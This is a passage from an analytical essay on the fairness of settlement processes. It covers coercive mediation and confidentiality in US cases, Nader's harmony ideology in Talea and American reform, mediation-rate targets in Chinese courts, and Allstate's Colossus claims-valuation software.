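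Her main example was the Texas case *Allen v. Leal*. A police officer had shot Noel and Rebecca Allen's 17-year-old son twice in the back while he lay on the ground, and they sued. In July 1998 they spent more than eight hours in mediation. According to their lawyer, the mediator told them perhaps 40 times that they had no chance of winning and that the case would destroy their family. They agreed to $90,000, then said they could not go through with it. The lawyer said the mediator harangued them for another hour and a half until they signed. They called the lawyer at about eleven that night to withdraw.

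The mediator testified that he was obliged to explain the risk, and that he knew of no similar shooting in which the regional federal appeals court had upheld a judgment for the claimant. If he was right, the Allens needed to hear it, but telling them 40 times looks more like an attempt to wear them down than to inform them.

The federal judge at first urged the Allens to make a choice they could live with. When they chose a trial, he wrote that bullying by mediators was unacceptable, but he was "gravely concerned" by the couple's attack on mediation and suggested that they were abusing the trial process. He left the dispute over the settlement to a state court, which held that the settlement was a binding contract. The Allens had not argued coercion in state court, so it did not decide whether the mediator had coerced them.

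Welsh expected courts to treat mediators as leniently as they treat judges who run settlement conferences, where courts rarely find coercion without an open threat. *Valchine*, decided a few months after her article appeared, was a partial exception because the appeal court took a mediator's alleged deceptions seriously. The later cases fit her prediction better.

One reply to Welsh is that people who let their lawyers negotiate are exercising self-determination too. The worker with the broken wrist may want money without having to explain her injury to an insurance manager. Welsh acknowledged that the early supporters had different visions and did not always achieve them, and that a mediator's evaluation can help people make informed choices. Losing direct participation therefore matters most to people who wanted to take part or had no lawyer to do it for them. Pressure on the final decision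 is more serious because it can harm anyone.

Welsh proposed a three-day cooling-off period, which the parties could not waive, before a mediated settlement became binding. Mediators would then have less reason to wear people down until they signed, because the agreement might fall through within days. The Allens could have withdrawn under this rule. It might not have helped the wife in *Valchine*, who did not go to court for a month and may have thought she could still object at the final hearing.

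A cooling-off period also has a drawback. A party could use the three days to demand a little more, and the other side might hold back its best offer in case that happened. But the delay is short, and someone who is content with the terms can just wait.

### Proving what happened in private

A party who wants to cancel a settlement must prove what the mediator said, often in a room with only the mediator and the party's own side present. Confidentiality laws may then stop the party from telling the court. California's law has very few exceptions. In 2015 it prevented a man from suing his own law firm for bad advice during a mediation, because he could not present evidence of what had happened there. The appeal court sympathised with him but said that only the legislature could change the rule.

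A Wisconsin case from 2014 had a similar result. A deaf man said a priest had sexually abused him at school when he was seventeen. He settled with the Archdiocese of Milwaukee in mediation without a lawyer, and later claimed the Archdiocese had misled him about what it could pay and what it had paid other victims. The court would not admit evidence of what was said in the mediation, so he could not try to prove fraud.

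Without confidentiality, the worker might not tell a mediator that she would accept $40,000, because the insurer could use the admission against her at trial. Mediators would also find it hard to remain neutral if disappointed parties could routinely call them as witnesses. These are reasons to keep exceptions to confidentiality narrow, but they do not justify protecting a mediator who lied to get an agreement.

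Since 2004, Florida law has expressly allowed evidence of what people said in mediation when someone has legal grounds to cancel the settlement. The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that eleven states and Washington, DC, had adopted by the time Tetunic wrote, allows similar evidence but does not compel the mediator to testify. Minnesota and Virginia require courts to cancel or change a settlement if a mediator's misconduct harmed a party's rights. In Virginia, misconduct includes failing to tell people at the start that they can consult their own lawyer.

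In a 1999 case about whether a mediated settlement was binding, a federal judge in California limited the damage to confidentiality by taking the mediator's evidence in private and sealing the record, even though the parties had waived confidentiality. He released the evidence only after deciding that its value outweighed any harm to mediation. Other courts could use the same procedure to hear a complaint without immediately making everything public. But without a recording or an independent witness, the judge may still have to choose between the mediator's account and that of someone who now regrets signing.

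## Harmony ideology from a Zapotec village to American dispute reform

In *Allen v. Leal*, a federal judge suggested that parents who wanted a trial over their son's death were abusing the trial process. In *Harmony Ideology*, the anthropologist Laura Nader uses the title phrase for the belief behind such remarks, that conflict is bad and agreement is good, whatever the dispute is about. She argued that the powerful can use this belief to control people with grievances, and that weaker groups can use it to protect themselves. She developed the idea in a Mexican village whose people went to court frequently.

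### How the courts of Talea made the balance

Talea de Castro is a town of the Zapotec, an indigenous people of Oaxaca in southern Mexico. About 2,000 people lived there when Nader did her fieldwork, between 1957 and 1969, and it had no road when she arrived. *History, Power, Ideology, and Culture* (Just 1992) describes the three officials who heard disputes. The *presidente*, who ran the town government, and the *síndico*, who was in charge of the police, dealt with most complaints together. Cases they could not settle went to the *alcalde*. The next level was the state's district court in Villa Alta, a day's hard travel away.

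These officials tried to "make the balance", or find terms that both sides and their neighbours could accept, so that everyone could go on living together. Unlike an American judge, who narrows a case to a few questions and excludes gossip, a Talean official widened the case, because he already knew who drank and who had been unfaithful, and he wanted to deal with whatever had caused the trouble. Officials preferred to end a case with a *convenio*, an agreement whose terms could go well beyond the original complaint.

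Levine (1991), in *Harmony, Law, and Anthropology*, quotes from the hearings. In a quarrel between a husband, his pregnant wife and her mother-in-law, the presidente begged them to calm down and said they could still reach a friendly settlement. He said he had no power to separate the couple. In an adultery case, he told a man and a woman that both were to blame and would be punished, and that he would look for a way for them to go home.

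Justice in the town was stern. There was a jail, nine out of ten defendants pleaded guilty, and almost every case went against the defendant. But weaker people could gain from the courts. According to Just, women used them to improve their position against husbands and lovers, although the same courts prosecuted women suspected of having abortions.

Nader told the broadcaster Michael Phillips, in *Laura Nader*, that Taleans were always litigating and always talking about harmony. They saw no contradiction, because they thought people reached harmony by arguing a matter out and then compromising. They presented themselves to outsiders as a united town. A dispute that reached Villa Alta meant unfamiliar rules, bribes and expense, and the state might punish the town for failing to keep order.

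Taleans had a proverb that a bad agreement is better than a good fight. Suppose a villager is owed 100 pesos and would certainly win in court in Villa Alta, but the journey and bribes would cost him 50. He would do better to accept an offer of 60. If going to court cost only 10, accepting the 60 would leave him 30 pesos worse off. The proverb would then be bad advice for him, though it could still be good advice for the town, because settling would keep the state out of its affairs.

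### Missionaries and the spread of an ideal

Nader came to doubt that the villagers' talk of harmony was purely Zapotec, partly because the proverb is Spanish. In *Controlling Processes*, Nader (1997) concluded that the Spanish crown and its missions had probably introduced this ideal of harmony. Missionaries went into the mountains before the soldiers and taught Christian peace to people whom Spain wanted to subdue. She found a parallel in the legal historian Martin Chanock's work on what are now Zambia and Malawi, where missionaries had helped shape what anthropologists later recorded as African customary law. Anthropologists often reported that indigenous peoples preferred conciliation, and if Nader is right, some of them were describing what missionaries had taught.

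On her account, the Zapotec then used the ideal against the people who had brought it, by settling their quarrels at home so that the state had no reason to intervene. She told Phillips that neither harmony nor controversy is good or evil in itself, and that one has to look at how each functions. Her theory is therefore more interesting than a simple attack on compromise, but also harder to test, because the same behaviour can count as submission or resistance.

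Levine thought her evidence could not show that missionaries brought the ideal of harmony or that villagers adopted it as a defence, because the book contains almost nothing about Talea between the conquest and the early twentieth century. He also doubted that the village was as united as it looked. Its officials came from the local elite, and their power depended partly on the town's isolation. Young men, disinherited sons and women had reasons to look for allies outside, in political parties, trade unions or Protestant churches. Keeping disputes in the village may therefore have shielded its leaders from challenges by other villagers, as well as protecting the town from the state.

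The case of Baptists near Atlanta suggests that people can also come to value harmony without having it imposed by a conqueror or anyone else who wants to control them. In Carol Greenhouse's study, as summarised by Just, these Baptists regarded disputing as un-Christian. They had begun to avoid it in the nineteenth century, when politics was dividing their community, and Greenhouse read their avoidance partly as a way of treating one another as equals.

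### The Pound Conference and the language of healing

In April 1976 judges, lawyers and scholars met in St Paul, Minnesota, to discuss why Americans were dissatisfied with their courts. The meeting became known as the Pound Conference, after the legal scholar Roscoe Pound, who had spoken there on the same subject in 1906. Frank Sander, a Harvard law professor, proposed matching different kinds of dispute to different procedures, and Chief Justice Warren Burger championed alternatives to trial.

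Burger had invited Nader. According to *A Life in the Law* (Goodale, 2005), the organisers presumably expected her to vouch for mediation in other cultures. Instead she drew on her research on American consumers and argued that more people needed access to formal courts. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn came to the podium to answer her, waving his arms.

Nader saw the conference as a reaction to the 1960s, when civil rights campaigners, women, consumers and Native Americans had pressed their claims in public and in court. Burger was telling Americans that they were too litigious and that a more civilised society would rely less on adversarial proceedings. Critics replied that nobody had shown there was a litigation explosion.

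Nader also thought the new vocabulary changed what people could complain about. Reformers talked less about right and wrong and more about treatment and communication. In international disputes over rivers, she found negotiators referring to a "perception of toxic poisoning". Under that wording, a factory owner who might otherwise have to stop polluting and pay for the damage needs only to explain things better. She noted that the stronger parties in these disputes preferred negotiation, which makes sense if a court would have treated both sides as equals. Her examples from the United States included officials who presented nuclear waste to Native American reservations as a "win-win" and the suppression of anger in custody mediation.

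But her own list of the reform's supporters includes conservatives worried about the rights movements as well as churches, therapists, businesses tired of legal fees, and left-wing activists who wanted to improve the courts. Many of these people cannot have meant to silence protest, so the critique has to rest on what the reforms did rather than what their supporters intended.

### Neighbourhood justice as a form of control

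The law professor Richard Abel, who edited *The Politics of Informal Justice* (1982), and the political scientist Christine Harrington, in *Shadow Justice* (1985), criticised the effects of programmes that offered to mediate quarrels between neighbours, relatives, landlords and tenants. Such programmes promised less government, but Abel argued that they could extend its reach. Police who once ignored a shouting match between neighbours could now refer it to a mediator, and the neighbours would leave with written promises about how to behave.

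The critics also objected that mediation turns shared grievances into private quarrels. Suppose 40 tenants live in a building with a failing boiler that would cost $30,000 to replace. If each mediates separately and accepts $50 off the rent, the landlord gives up $2,000 and doesn't replace the boiler. Each tenant has been heard and has signed an agreement, so none has much reason to organise the others. If they had discussed the problem with each other, they might have gone to court together or withheld their rent.

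In *Thinking Disputes*, Cain and Kulcsar found a similar bias in academic research. They thought researchers presumed that the parties to a dispute are of the same kind. The word "disputants" covers two angry neighbours as well as a tenant and a property company, although the company has lawyers and many other tenants.

The boiler example shows how mediation could absorb a protest. A small claims court could do the same by hearing the tenants one at a time, but a judgment against the landlord would be public, and the other 39 tenants could use it. How often mediation absorbs protests depends on who comes to it and with what complaints.

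### What the neighbourhood justice centres did

The American Bar Association (1976) sent the White House the report of a task force set up after the Pound Conference. Griffin Bell, who had chaired the task force, became attorney general the following year. In March 1978, three experimental neighbourhood justice centres opened with federal money in Atlanta, Kansas City and Los Angeles.

Cook, Roehl and Sheppard (1980), in *Neighborhood Justice Centers Field Test Final Evaluation Report*, followed the centres for their first 15 months. The centres took 3,947 cases and resolved nearly half. They had no significant effect on the courts' caseloads, which fits Abel's suspicion that such programmes mostly handle quarrels that would have taken little of a judge's time. But each centre received only about 88 cases a month, which is very few if the aim was to pacify a city.

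The report's opening example shows how hard it is to say whether people came to mediation voluntarily. Two families, whom the evaluators called the Johnsons and the Browns, had fallen out over their young children. After weeks of fights and damage to houses and cars, each filed criminal charges against the other. At the first court date, the judge and one family's lawyer recommended taking the case to a neighbourhood justice centre. Fifteen relatives met three mediators for six and a half hours. The families agreed to stop the abuse, have as little contact as possible and follow a set procedure for any new problem.

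Nobody ordered the families to attend, but they had charges pending and a judge had told them what he thought they should do. Harrington, who studied the Kansas City centre, found that most of its cases came from police, prosecutors and courts. Few people seem to have sought mediation on their own, and Cook and colleagues recommended research into better ways of reaching the public. This supports the critics' doubts about whether participation was voluntary. It also counts against the idea that Americans had absorbed a belief in harmony, because people who held that belief would have needed less persuading.

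Civil and consumer disputes reached a hearing less often than personal ones, so the centres mostly mediated between people who knew each other. A feud between two families is unlikely to start a political movement. The critique applies better to a tenant or customer whose complaint many others share, but those disputes were mediated less often.

Six months later, a large majority of interviewees said that their agreements still held and that they were satisfied with the process. The evaluators found the centres faster and more satisfying than the courts for most personal disputes, though agreements in these disputes tended to hold up less well than those in civil disputes. Roehl and Cook (1982), in *Neighborhood Justice Centers Field Test*, concluded that the centres had met their goals of resolving disputes cheaply, quickly and fairly.

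The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion implies. RSI's summary of the study, *Neighborhood Justice Centers Field Test Final Evaluation Report*, notes that the researchers interviewed someone in only 1,301 of 2,990 cases. They compared the centres with courts in just two cities, and they began tracking 2,501 court cases but followed only 149 to the end. As in Albuquerque, satisfaction cannot show whether the terms were fair.

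### An ideology and its effects

Nader herself warned in a footnote that an ideology must be kept separate from behaviour and its consequences. Burger's speeches show that a powerful official praised harmony, but not that anyone dropped a good claim because of it. To find that out, researchers would have to compare people with similar grievances who had and had not been offered mediation, and see how many in each group sued, organised or won changes that helped others. The 1980 evaluation did not include this comparison.

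The broader history is also inconclusive. Nader observed that Americans had become subdued by the 1980s, but the end of the Vietnam War could also explain why there were fewer protests. Americans also kept suing. New civil cases in the federal courts roughly doubled in the decade after the Pound Conference, but many were routine claims about benefits and debts, so the increase is only weak evidence that rights campaigners kept their access to judges.

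Many people in a dispute want it to end. The Johnsons and the Browns told interviewers they were relieved to have avoided a trial and possible jail sentences, and they had no further trouble before one family moved away. A court could have decided who damaged which car, but the families would still have been neighbours. Abel accepted that informal justice appeals to people partly because it promises things worth having, such as speed, low cost and a chance to take part.

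Courts can also pacify people. A judge can order strikers back to work, and a ten-year lawsuit may exhaust a movement more thoroughly than an afternoon of mediation. Goodale compares Nader's position with that of the Marxist historian E. P. Thompson, who thought that eighteenth-century English law served the propertied classes but also restrained them, because they had to obey its forms. That restraint is a good reason to value access to courts, but it does not make every private agreement a defeat. In countries where harmony is state policy, such as China, judges may also press people to settle.

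The theory's most serious weakness is that any reaction to mediation can count as support for the theory. Resentment counts as evidence of coercion, and satisfaction as evidence that the ideology has worked. In *Controlling Processes*, Nader also discussed American women who chose breast implants, and called choice an illusion when advertisers and surgeons had shaped what the women wanted. She relied partly on women who had changed their minds after medical complications. Their regret is evidence about their own choices, but not about the choices of women who remained content.

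A fairer test would be whether people are still content once they know more. The mediator could tell the tenant with the failing boiler what a judge could order, how long it would take, and that 39 neighbours have the same complaint. If she still prefers $50 and a quiet life, her preference deserves respect, but if she changes her mind, her earlier satisfaction depended on not knowing these things.

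## Settlement rates as targets in Chinese courts

Around 2004 China's leaders adopted the goal of a "harmonious society", and the courts took it as a reason to settle more cases. The judge who hears a civil case can also mediate it, and gives judgment if the parties do not agree. Chinese court mediation is therefore more like a settlement conference run by the trial judge than like the volunteer mediation in Albuquerque. A written record of the parties' agreement has the same force as a judgment once the court has served it on them. From 2008 the share of cases settled counted in official assessments, which gave judges a personal stake in settling the cases they heard.

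### From mediation to judgment and back

In *Litigation Mediation in China*, Zhang Weiping (2014) traces mediation by judges to the areas the Communists controlled before 1949, where judges often had no statutes to apply. Ma Xiwu, who became the model for other judges, went to the scene of a dispute, investigated it and talked the parties into agreeing. Zhang also cites historical evidence that Qing magistrates usually ruled on cases instead of mediating them, although supporters of mediation often appeal to a much older Chinese tradition.

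Gu Jiajie (2019), in *Changes and Reforms in Litigation Mediation System with Chinese Characteristics*, tracks the share of civil cases that ended in mediation over most of the period since 1949. The share reached 87 per cent in 1978. In the 1980s judges often dragged out mediation without deciding the case, or used the prospect of a judgment to press people into agreeing. The Supreme People's Court admitted in 1987 that some mediation had been neither lawful nor voluntary. A new civil procedure law in 1991 dropped an earlier instruction to emphasise mediation and required judges to decide promptly if it failed. By 2002 the share had fallen to 41 per cent.

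The courts then changed direction again. *From Mediatory to Adjudicatory Justice* (Fu and Cullen, 2011) describes a retreat from reform late in Xiao Yang's presidency of the Supreme People's Court, which ended in 2008. Judges had found that closing a case often did not end the quarrel. In 2007 the court told them to mediate where they could and give judgment where they should. A year later the Communist Party commission that oversees the courts put mediation first. Fu and Palmer (2015) see a political motive, since the party promotes mediation most in times of crisis, real or perceived. They warn that this risks becoming a "turn against law", a phrase from the title of a 2011 article by legal scholar Carl Minzner.

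| Year | Civil cases mediated (Gu's figures) | Official policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 86.9% | Mediation as the main method |
| 1991 | 73.1% | Mediation must be voluntary and lawful |
| 2002 | 41.1% | The same, just before the revival |
| 2007 | 46.4% | Combine mediation and judgment |
| 2012 | 60.3% | Mediation first |
| 2014 | 47.8% | Regulate mediation |
| 2017 | 35.8% | The same |

The percentages depend heavily on which cases are counted. The Supreme People's Court reported in 2005 that judges had mediated 1.33 million civil cases, or 31 per cent. Gu counts almost the same number of mediations for 2004 but gets 43 per cent because he excludes cases that ended for procedural reasons. Courts could also add the cases that claimants withdrew. On that measure, Wang's *People's Congress Representatives Criticize SPC's Mediation Policy* gives 62.0 per cent for 2009, 65.3 per cent for 2010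 and 67.3 per cent for 2011.

### How the rate became a target

In 2008 the Supreme People's Court made the mediation rate one of its measures of court performance. In 2011 it said that assessment results should be a main basis for honours and promotion. *An Uphill Battle* (Chan, 2016) describes a scoring matrix that rated judges on fairness, efficiency and effectiveness. Some Chinese academics warned that stressing settlement rates could lead to abusive mediation.

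According to Zhang Weiping, the combined rate of mediations and withdrawals became a "hard indicator" of a court's performance, and a few courts announced that they wanted no judgments at all. Peng Xuefeng, a delegate to the National People's Congress, publicly criticised this goal.

Local newspapers praised courts with very high settlement rates. *An Empirical Study of Mediation Rates in Civil Litigation* (Zhang Jiajun, 2012) collected some of these reports. In one, a judge in Hebei province had settled 98 per cent of his cases. A rural tribunal in Henan claimed 100 per cent for the first half of 2008, when it had received 67 cases and closed 50, all by mediation. The 17 still open may have arrived late, but a court can always reach 100 per cent by postponing the cases that won't settle. Zhang's own research found that the rate generally stayed below 60 per cent, whatever the type of case.

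The target strengthened a preference for mediation that judges already had. A judgment needs findings of fact and legal reasons, and in a difficult case the judge may have to consult superiors first. If a later review finds the judgment wrong, the judge can lose a bonus or a promotion. A mediated agreement avoids all of this. It also improves the court's appeal rate, another of the indicators, because nobody appeals against it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Why Basic Courts Mediate*, Han Bao observed three courts in north-western China and thought their judges leaned towards mediation almost without noticing.

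The parties' own reasons to settle changed much less. A 2006 rule halved the court fee for cases that ended in mediation or withdrawal, but Gu considers such incentives few and scattered. He concludes that official policy moved the rate mainly by changing what judges did.

### Delay, hints and family pressure

Suppose a judge has settled 50 of her last 100 cases and her court expects 60. She could make up the difference by finding ten cases in which both sides would gain from a deal, or ten in which one party can't wait for a judgment. Her settlement rate would be the same either way, because it doesn't record who settled or how she got them to agree.

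The evidence for delay comes mostly from the 1980s, when complaints about endless mediation helped bring about the 1991 law. Zhang Weiping reports that in the later campaign repeated attempts at mediation could take as much time and effort as a judgment. In theory a judge had six months to finish a case, or a year with the court president's permission, which is long enough to matter to someone waiting for unpaid wages.

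A judge who both mediates and decides a case will find it hard to avoid hinting at the judgment. Mediation can take place even after the hearing, when she only has to write the decision. If she then tells a claimant that 30,000 yuan would be sensible, the claimant will probably take it as a forecast of the judgment. Philip Huang, in *Court Mediation in China, Past and Present*, found that what people call mediation in China ranges from helping two sides talk to something close to adjudication. An honest hint can help someone without a lawyer, but a judge who needs an agreement has a reason to make both sides pessimistic about their chances in court.

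Since 2004 judges have also been able to invite companies, organisations and individuals with a particular relationship to a party to help with mediation. Zhang Weiping explains that courts find out whose presence would help, tell those people about the case and persuade them to work for an agreement. An uncle may well understand a family quarrel better than a judge, but the rule is broad enough to include an employer, and a worker may find it hard to refuse terms her manager recommends. Zhang Weiping gives no figures for how often such help becomes pressure.

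Courts could also manage the reported mediation rate itself. *Understanding China's Court Mediation Surge* (2018) draws on long fieldwork at a court in central China. The court responded to incentives from Beijing by using all the discretion the scoring rules allowed to raise its overall mediation rate as much as possible. Zhang Weiping adds that many people doubted the published rates. Part of the rise between 2007 and 2012 may therefore have been a change in reporting, which would make the statistics less reliable but would not harm the parties.

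### Enforcement as a test of consent

People who have freely agreed to pay should be more likely to do so than people ordered to pay by a court. If many mediated agreements need compulsory enforcement, something has gone wrong. The rate of compulsory enforcement is a better check than a satisfaction survey because it measures what people did.

Zhang Weiping cites a 2012 study by Li Hao, which found that large numbers of mediated cases were going to compulsory enforcement. In his view this destroyed mediation's supposed advantage over judgment. He also cites Li Li, who examined eight years of cases in one area and found that parties went back on 60 per cent of agreements in contract cases, 52 per cent in property cases and 23 per cent in marriage cases. These figures come from a single area, and Zhang Weiping does not say how often people there failed to obey judgments.

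Even with that figure, a simple comparison could mislead, because cases that settle easily are probably ones in which the defendant was willing to pay anyway. In an invented example, a campaign moves 20 of a court's 100 cases from judgment to mediation. Six of the 20 would have needed enforcement after a judgment, but 12 need it after a reluctant agreement.

| | Mediated | Of these, needing enforcement | Judged | Of these, needing enforcement | Total needing enforcement |
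|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 40 | 10 (25%) | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40 |
| During the campaign | 60 | 22 (37%) | 40 | 24 (60%) | 46 |

The campaign has made matters worse, but mediation still looks much better than judgment during the campaign. The useful comparison is between the totals before and after it. Zhang Weiping draws this kind of conclusion when he says that promoting mediation did not make people more likely to pay without enforcement.

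The test also gives more information about the defendant than about the claimant. If a judge persuades a claimant who is owed 10,000 yuan to accept 4,000, the defendant may pay that afternoon. The agreement will then never need enforcement, even though the claimant was the one under pressure. And a defendant who breaks an agreement may have signed it freely, to delay payment for a few months.

Divorce shows this weakness most clearly. Zhang Jiajun found that courts mediated family cases more often than contract or property cases, and Li Li found that spouses kept their agreements more often than other parties did. These results can look like success even when a wife is in danger. If a judge persuades her to withdraw her petition and go home to a husband who beats her, the case counts towards the combined rate and leaves nothing to enforce, so the enforcement records will not show the danger.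 A court would have to screen for violence to find it, as the Washington court did, but judges get no credit towards a target for doing so.

### Why a settlement could still be worth having

When enforcement is weak, a creditor may do better to settle for less than the full claim, as in small claims. Suppose a supplier has a 50 per cent chance of collecting a judgment for 100,000 yuan, which makes the judgment worth 50,000. An agreement for 70,000 with a 90 per cent chance of payment is worth 63,000. The 2004 rules make such an agreement possible by letting a relative or business partner guarantee the payment and letting the court enforce the guarantee directly. If she has only the debtor's promise and a 60 per cent chance of payment, the same 70,000 is worth 42,000, and she should ask for judgment. Weak enforcement is therefore a reason to settle only if agreements are more reliable than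 judgments, and Li Hao's and Li Li's findings cast doubt on that.

The other defence is that the courts were overwhelmed. On Gu's figures, the cases that could have ended in either mediation or judgment rose from 3.2 million in 2002 to 5.0 million in 2012. Mediation took up nearly all of this growth, while judgments rose only from about 1.9 million to 2.0 million. A court that cannot write more judgments may have to choose between settling cases and leaving people to wait. But by 2017 judgments had reached 5.2 million, so Chinese courts were able to decide far more cases once official policy changed.

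Peerenboom and He (2008) describe China's approach to disputes as pragmatic, with officials returning to older methods when newer ones disappointed them. Some older methods had advantages where the law was incomplete or rigid. The rules also let a settlement cover more than the claimant had sued for, so two business partners could resolve several disputes at once.

Zhao Xudong (2007), in *A Comment on the Forceful Elements of the Judicial Mediation*, went further and defended the pressure itself, though not bullying. He argued that some compulsion is compatible with litigants' rights and makes court mediation more effective than mediation by anyone else. Gu would accept compulsory attendance too, with limits on when courts could order it and a remedy for those who objected. But a duty to attend is very different from being pressed to settle by a judge who will be assessed on the result.

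Like Fiss, Zhang Weiping values judgments because they explain the law, and he thinks China needs such explanation more than Western countries do because its legal rules are less firmly established. For the same reason, he doubts that the Western enthusiasm for mediation is a good guide for Chinese courts.

### Dropping the target and settling before the case begins

From 2013 the mediation rate was a reference figure rather than a binding target. Over the next two years judges mediated 332,000 fewer cases annually while their caseload grew, which is good evidence that the target had affected how many cases they mediated. The later fall in the rate is harder to interpret, because the number of mediated cases rose by 8 per cent between 2014 and 2017 while the caseload rose by 44 per cent.

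Officials then turned to settling disputes before a court accepts the case. The Supreme People's Court (2009) had already called for closer links between the courts and outside mediators. Since 2012 the law has allowed mediation after someone brings a claim to court but before the court registers it, unless a party refuses. According to Huang Sumei's *On Strengthening the Link between Litigation and Mediation* (2023), the Supreme People's Court first used the phrase "governing litigation at its source" in 2019. The Supreme People's Court (2020) told judges to place staff in outside mediation centres and to check, before registering a claim, whether it could go elsewhere.

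The main reason is again the caseload. *Current Situation and Optimization of Mediation Mechanism in China* (2024) says courts have too many cases for too few judges and should stop disputes from flooding in. The Shandong High People's Court's *Analysis of Trial and Enforcement Work in 2022* reports that courts in that province alone mediated 985,000 disputes before filing and resolved 573,000 of them (58 per cent).

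Some of those people no doubt got their money sooner than a court could have awarded it. But Huang Sumei finds that mediation before filing tends to become compulsory in practice. Few people want to mediate that early. In a survey Zhang Weiping cites, 50.7 per cent were willing to mediate during the court hearing, but only 14.8 per cent before the defendant's deadline to answer had passed, probably because people cannot judge an offer until they have seen the other side's evidence. During this mediation, the six-month limit on judges has not yet started to run, so the claimant has less protection against delay than under the old campaign.

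The newest rules are in a national regulation on commercial mediation, which came into force on 1 May 2026. San, Li and Ma (2026), in *The Commercial Mediation Regulation Takes Effect*, explain that any party can refuse to take part and that the parties can stop at any time. Their example is two companies that disagree about one batch of goods but want to keep working together. Such companies can usually afford to refuse, but the 2020 policy also covers labour, consumer and traffic-injury disputes, where the claimant is often one person who needs the money.

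## Company claims handling, from Allstate's Colossus to customer-service AI

A Chinese judge with a mediation target gained from closing a case, whatever the amount. A company handling a claim against itself also gains by paying less. Most such claims never reach a judge or mediator, because an insurance adjuster or customer-service agent makes an offer and the customer accepts it or gives up. Companies have used software for part of this work since at least the 1990s.

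### How Colossus valued an injury

Allstate, one of the largest American car insurers, introduced a program called Colossus in the mid-1990s to help its adjusters value injury claims. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) reproduces an agreement between Allstate and state regulators that describes how the program worked.

An adjuster entered details of the injury, the treatment and the prognosis. Colossus compared them with about 600 injury profiles, applied some 10,000 rules and assigned the injury severity points. It converted the points into a range of dollar amounts for general damages, which compensate for pain and other non-financial losses. The adjuster added medical bills and lost wages, and entered the claimant's share of the blame, if any. Colossus reduced its recommendation by that share.

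In the wrist case, suppose the program values the worker's general damages at $60,000 and the adjuster adds $40,000 for medical bills and lost wages. The adjuster also thinks she was 40 per cent to blame for the collision, so Colossus recommends 60 per cent of the $100,000 total, or $60,000. If the insurer had set the program to value general damages 20 per cent lower, the recommendation would be $52,800. If the adjuster had instead put her share of the blame at 50 per cent, it would be $50,000. She would see only the offer, so she could not tell that either change had lowered it.

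Tuning means changing the rate at which Colossus converts points to dollars. Allstate reviewed its tuning in 119 regions every 12 to 18 months so that the recommendations would follow recent settlements. Under the procedure in the 2010 agreement, the company divides the total it paid on a sample of closed claims by the total Colossus recommended for them. If the result is below 0.98 or above 1.02, it generally retunes that region.

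Retuning Colossus to match past settlements keeps its recommendations close to what claims actually settle for, but Allstate negotiated those settlements itself. Suppose its adjusters settle for 5 per cent less than Colossus recommends, and the next retuning lowers the recommendations to match. If this happens five times, the recommendations fall by 23 per cent for the same injuries. They would rise in the same way if claimants kept getting more than Colossus recommended, but an insurer, as a repeat player, usually has the stronger bargaining position.

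### The strategy and the allegations

In 1993 and 1994 Allstate redesigned its claims handling with the consulting firm McKinsey. Allstate's injury payments had been rising faster than inflation, medical prices and the industry average. One of McKinsey's slides was titled "Good Hands or Boxing Gloves", a play on Allstate's slogan, according to Insurance Journal's *Allstate Settles In Missouri Disputed Records Case* (2008). Allstate called McKinsey's records trade secrets and refused to give them to an injured man and his lawyers. A Missouri judge fined the company $25,000 a day for contempt.

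In April 2008 Allstate published about 150,000 pages of the documents. PropertyCasualty360 (2008) reported speculation that Allstate's strategy was to make a low first offer and then take a much harder line with anyone who refused it. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog accused Allstate of systematically underpaying claims. According to Insurance Journal (2008), Allstate replied that critics had taken snippets out of context. It also said that a Kentucky jury had seen some of the documents during a two-week trial and decided unanimously in its favour in less than two hours.

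The most detailed allegations about Colossus come from Romano and Hunter's *Low Ball* (2012), a report for the Consumer Federation of America. Mark Romano had been Allstate's leading expert on the program. He and Hunter describe how an insurer could tune it to produce a chosen percentage of savings, or leave jury verdicts and other high payments out of the sample used for retuning. An insurer could also lower offers through the details its adjusters entered, such as recording an injury as resolved when a doctor expected the patient to need more treatment.

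Romano and Hunter quote testimony from a lawsuit against insurers and software companies. A director at Computer Sciences Corporation, which sold Colossus, said that some customers had at one time saved an average of about 19 or 19.8 per cent. A company vice president agreed that an insurer could turn the tuning up and down like a water spigot. An earlier owner of the program had predicted it would save Allstate about $308 million.

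This testimony is good evidence that sellers promoted Colossus as a way to pay less, but it does not establish that the lower payments were unfair, because insurers may have been overpaying some claims before. Judging fairness would require comparing individual payments with the medical evidence and with court awards for similar injuries.

The lawsuit, *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*, settled in 2009. Romano and Hunter put the payments to class members at more than $400 million. Even a large settlement does not prove wrongdoing, and no court found that Colossus had been used to cheat anyone.

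The older redesign of Allstate's claims handling is still causing disputes. In May 2026 a New Mexico homeowner sued the company, alleging that the programme led it to refuse to pay for hail damage, according to Insurance Business' *Homeowner drags Allstate's McKinsey claims program back into court*.

### The regulators' settlement

State regulators began examining Allstate's injury claims in March 2009. Their examiner spent more than 8,500 hours on the work, interviewed over 40 current and former employees, and received data on nearly two million claims. The regulators did not find "institutional issues involving underpayment", though they thought managers should supervise the use of Colossus more closely. They also found no evidence of a rule requiring adjusters to settle near the program's figure.

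Steve Nachman, a New York official, told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that Colossus had been a "black box to regulators". He said Allstate's use of it had not always allowed for regional differences or reflected recent settlements, but he saw nothing wrong with such software if insurers used it properly.

The regulators had planned to review individual claim files if they thought it necessary, but decided against it, so the agreement contains no finding on whether any particular person was underpaid. Romano and Hunter also complain that the examiners never interviewed Romano, and that the agreement does not mention any check on whether adjusters entered accurate details. The examination gives some reassurance about Allstate's general policy, but it cannot rule out the subtler methods that Romano and Hunter describe.

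Allstate agreed to follow a stricter procedure for tuning Colossus, to audit its own use of the program and to warn claimants that it might be used. It also agreed not to reward adjusters for settling above or below the program's figure, which would remove one reason to press a claimant too hard. But according to Romano and Hunter, the agreement did not cover the pay of the adjusters' superiors. Romano's own pay at Allstate had depended partly on the average cost of claims.

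Allstate paid $10 million, which went to 45 states according to Claims Journal (2010). The money was mainly for training insurance examiners to monitor claims software, and none of it went to claimants. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing, the regulators gave up disciplinary action over the matters they had examined, and the examination papers stayed confidential. Fiss's complaint about settlements applies here because the public got new rules for Allstate but no judgment on whether its past offers had been fair.

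The regulators did think claims software could make decisions more objective and efficient. Two people with the same fracture should get similar offers even if only one has a sympathetic adjuster. A program with fixed rules might also reduce ethnic gaps like the one in Albuquerque, but not if adjusters recorded the injuries of different groups differently or if the settlements used to tune it already contained the gap.

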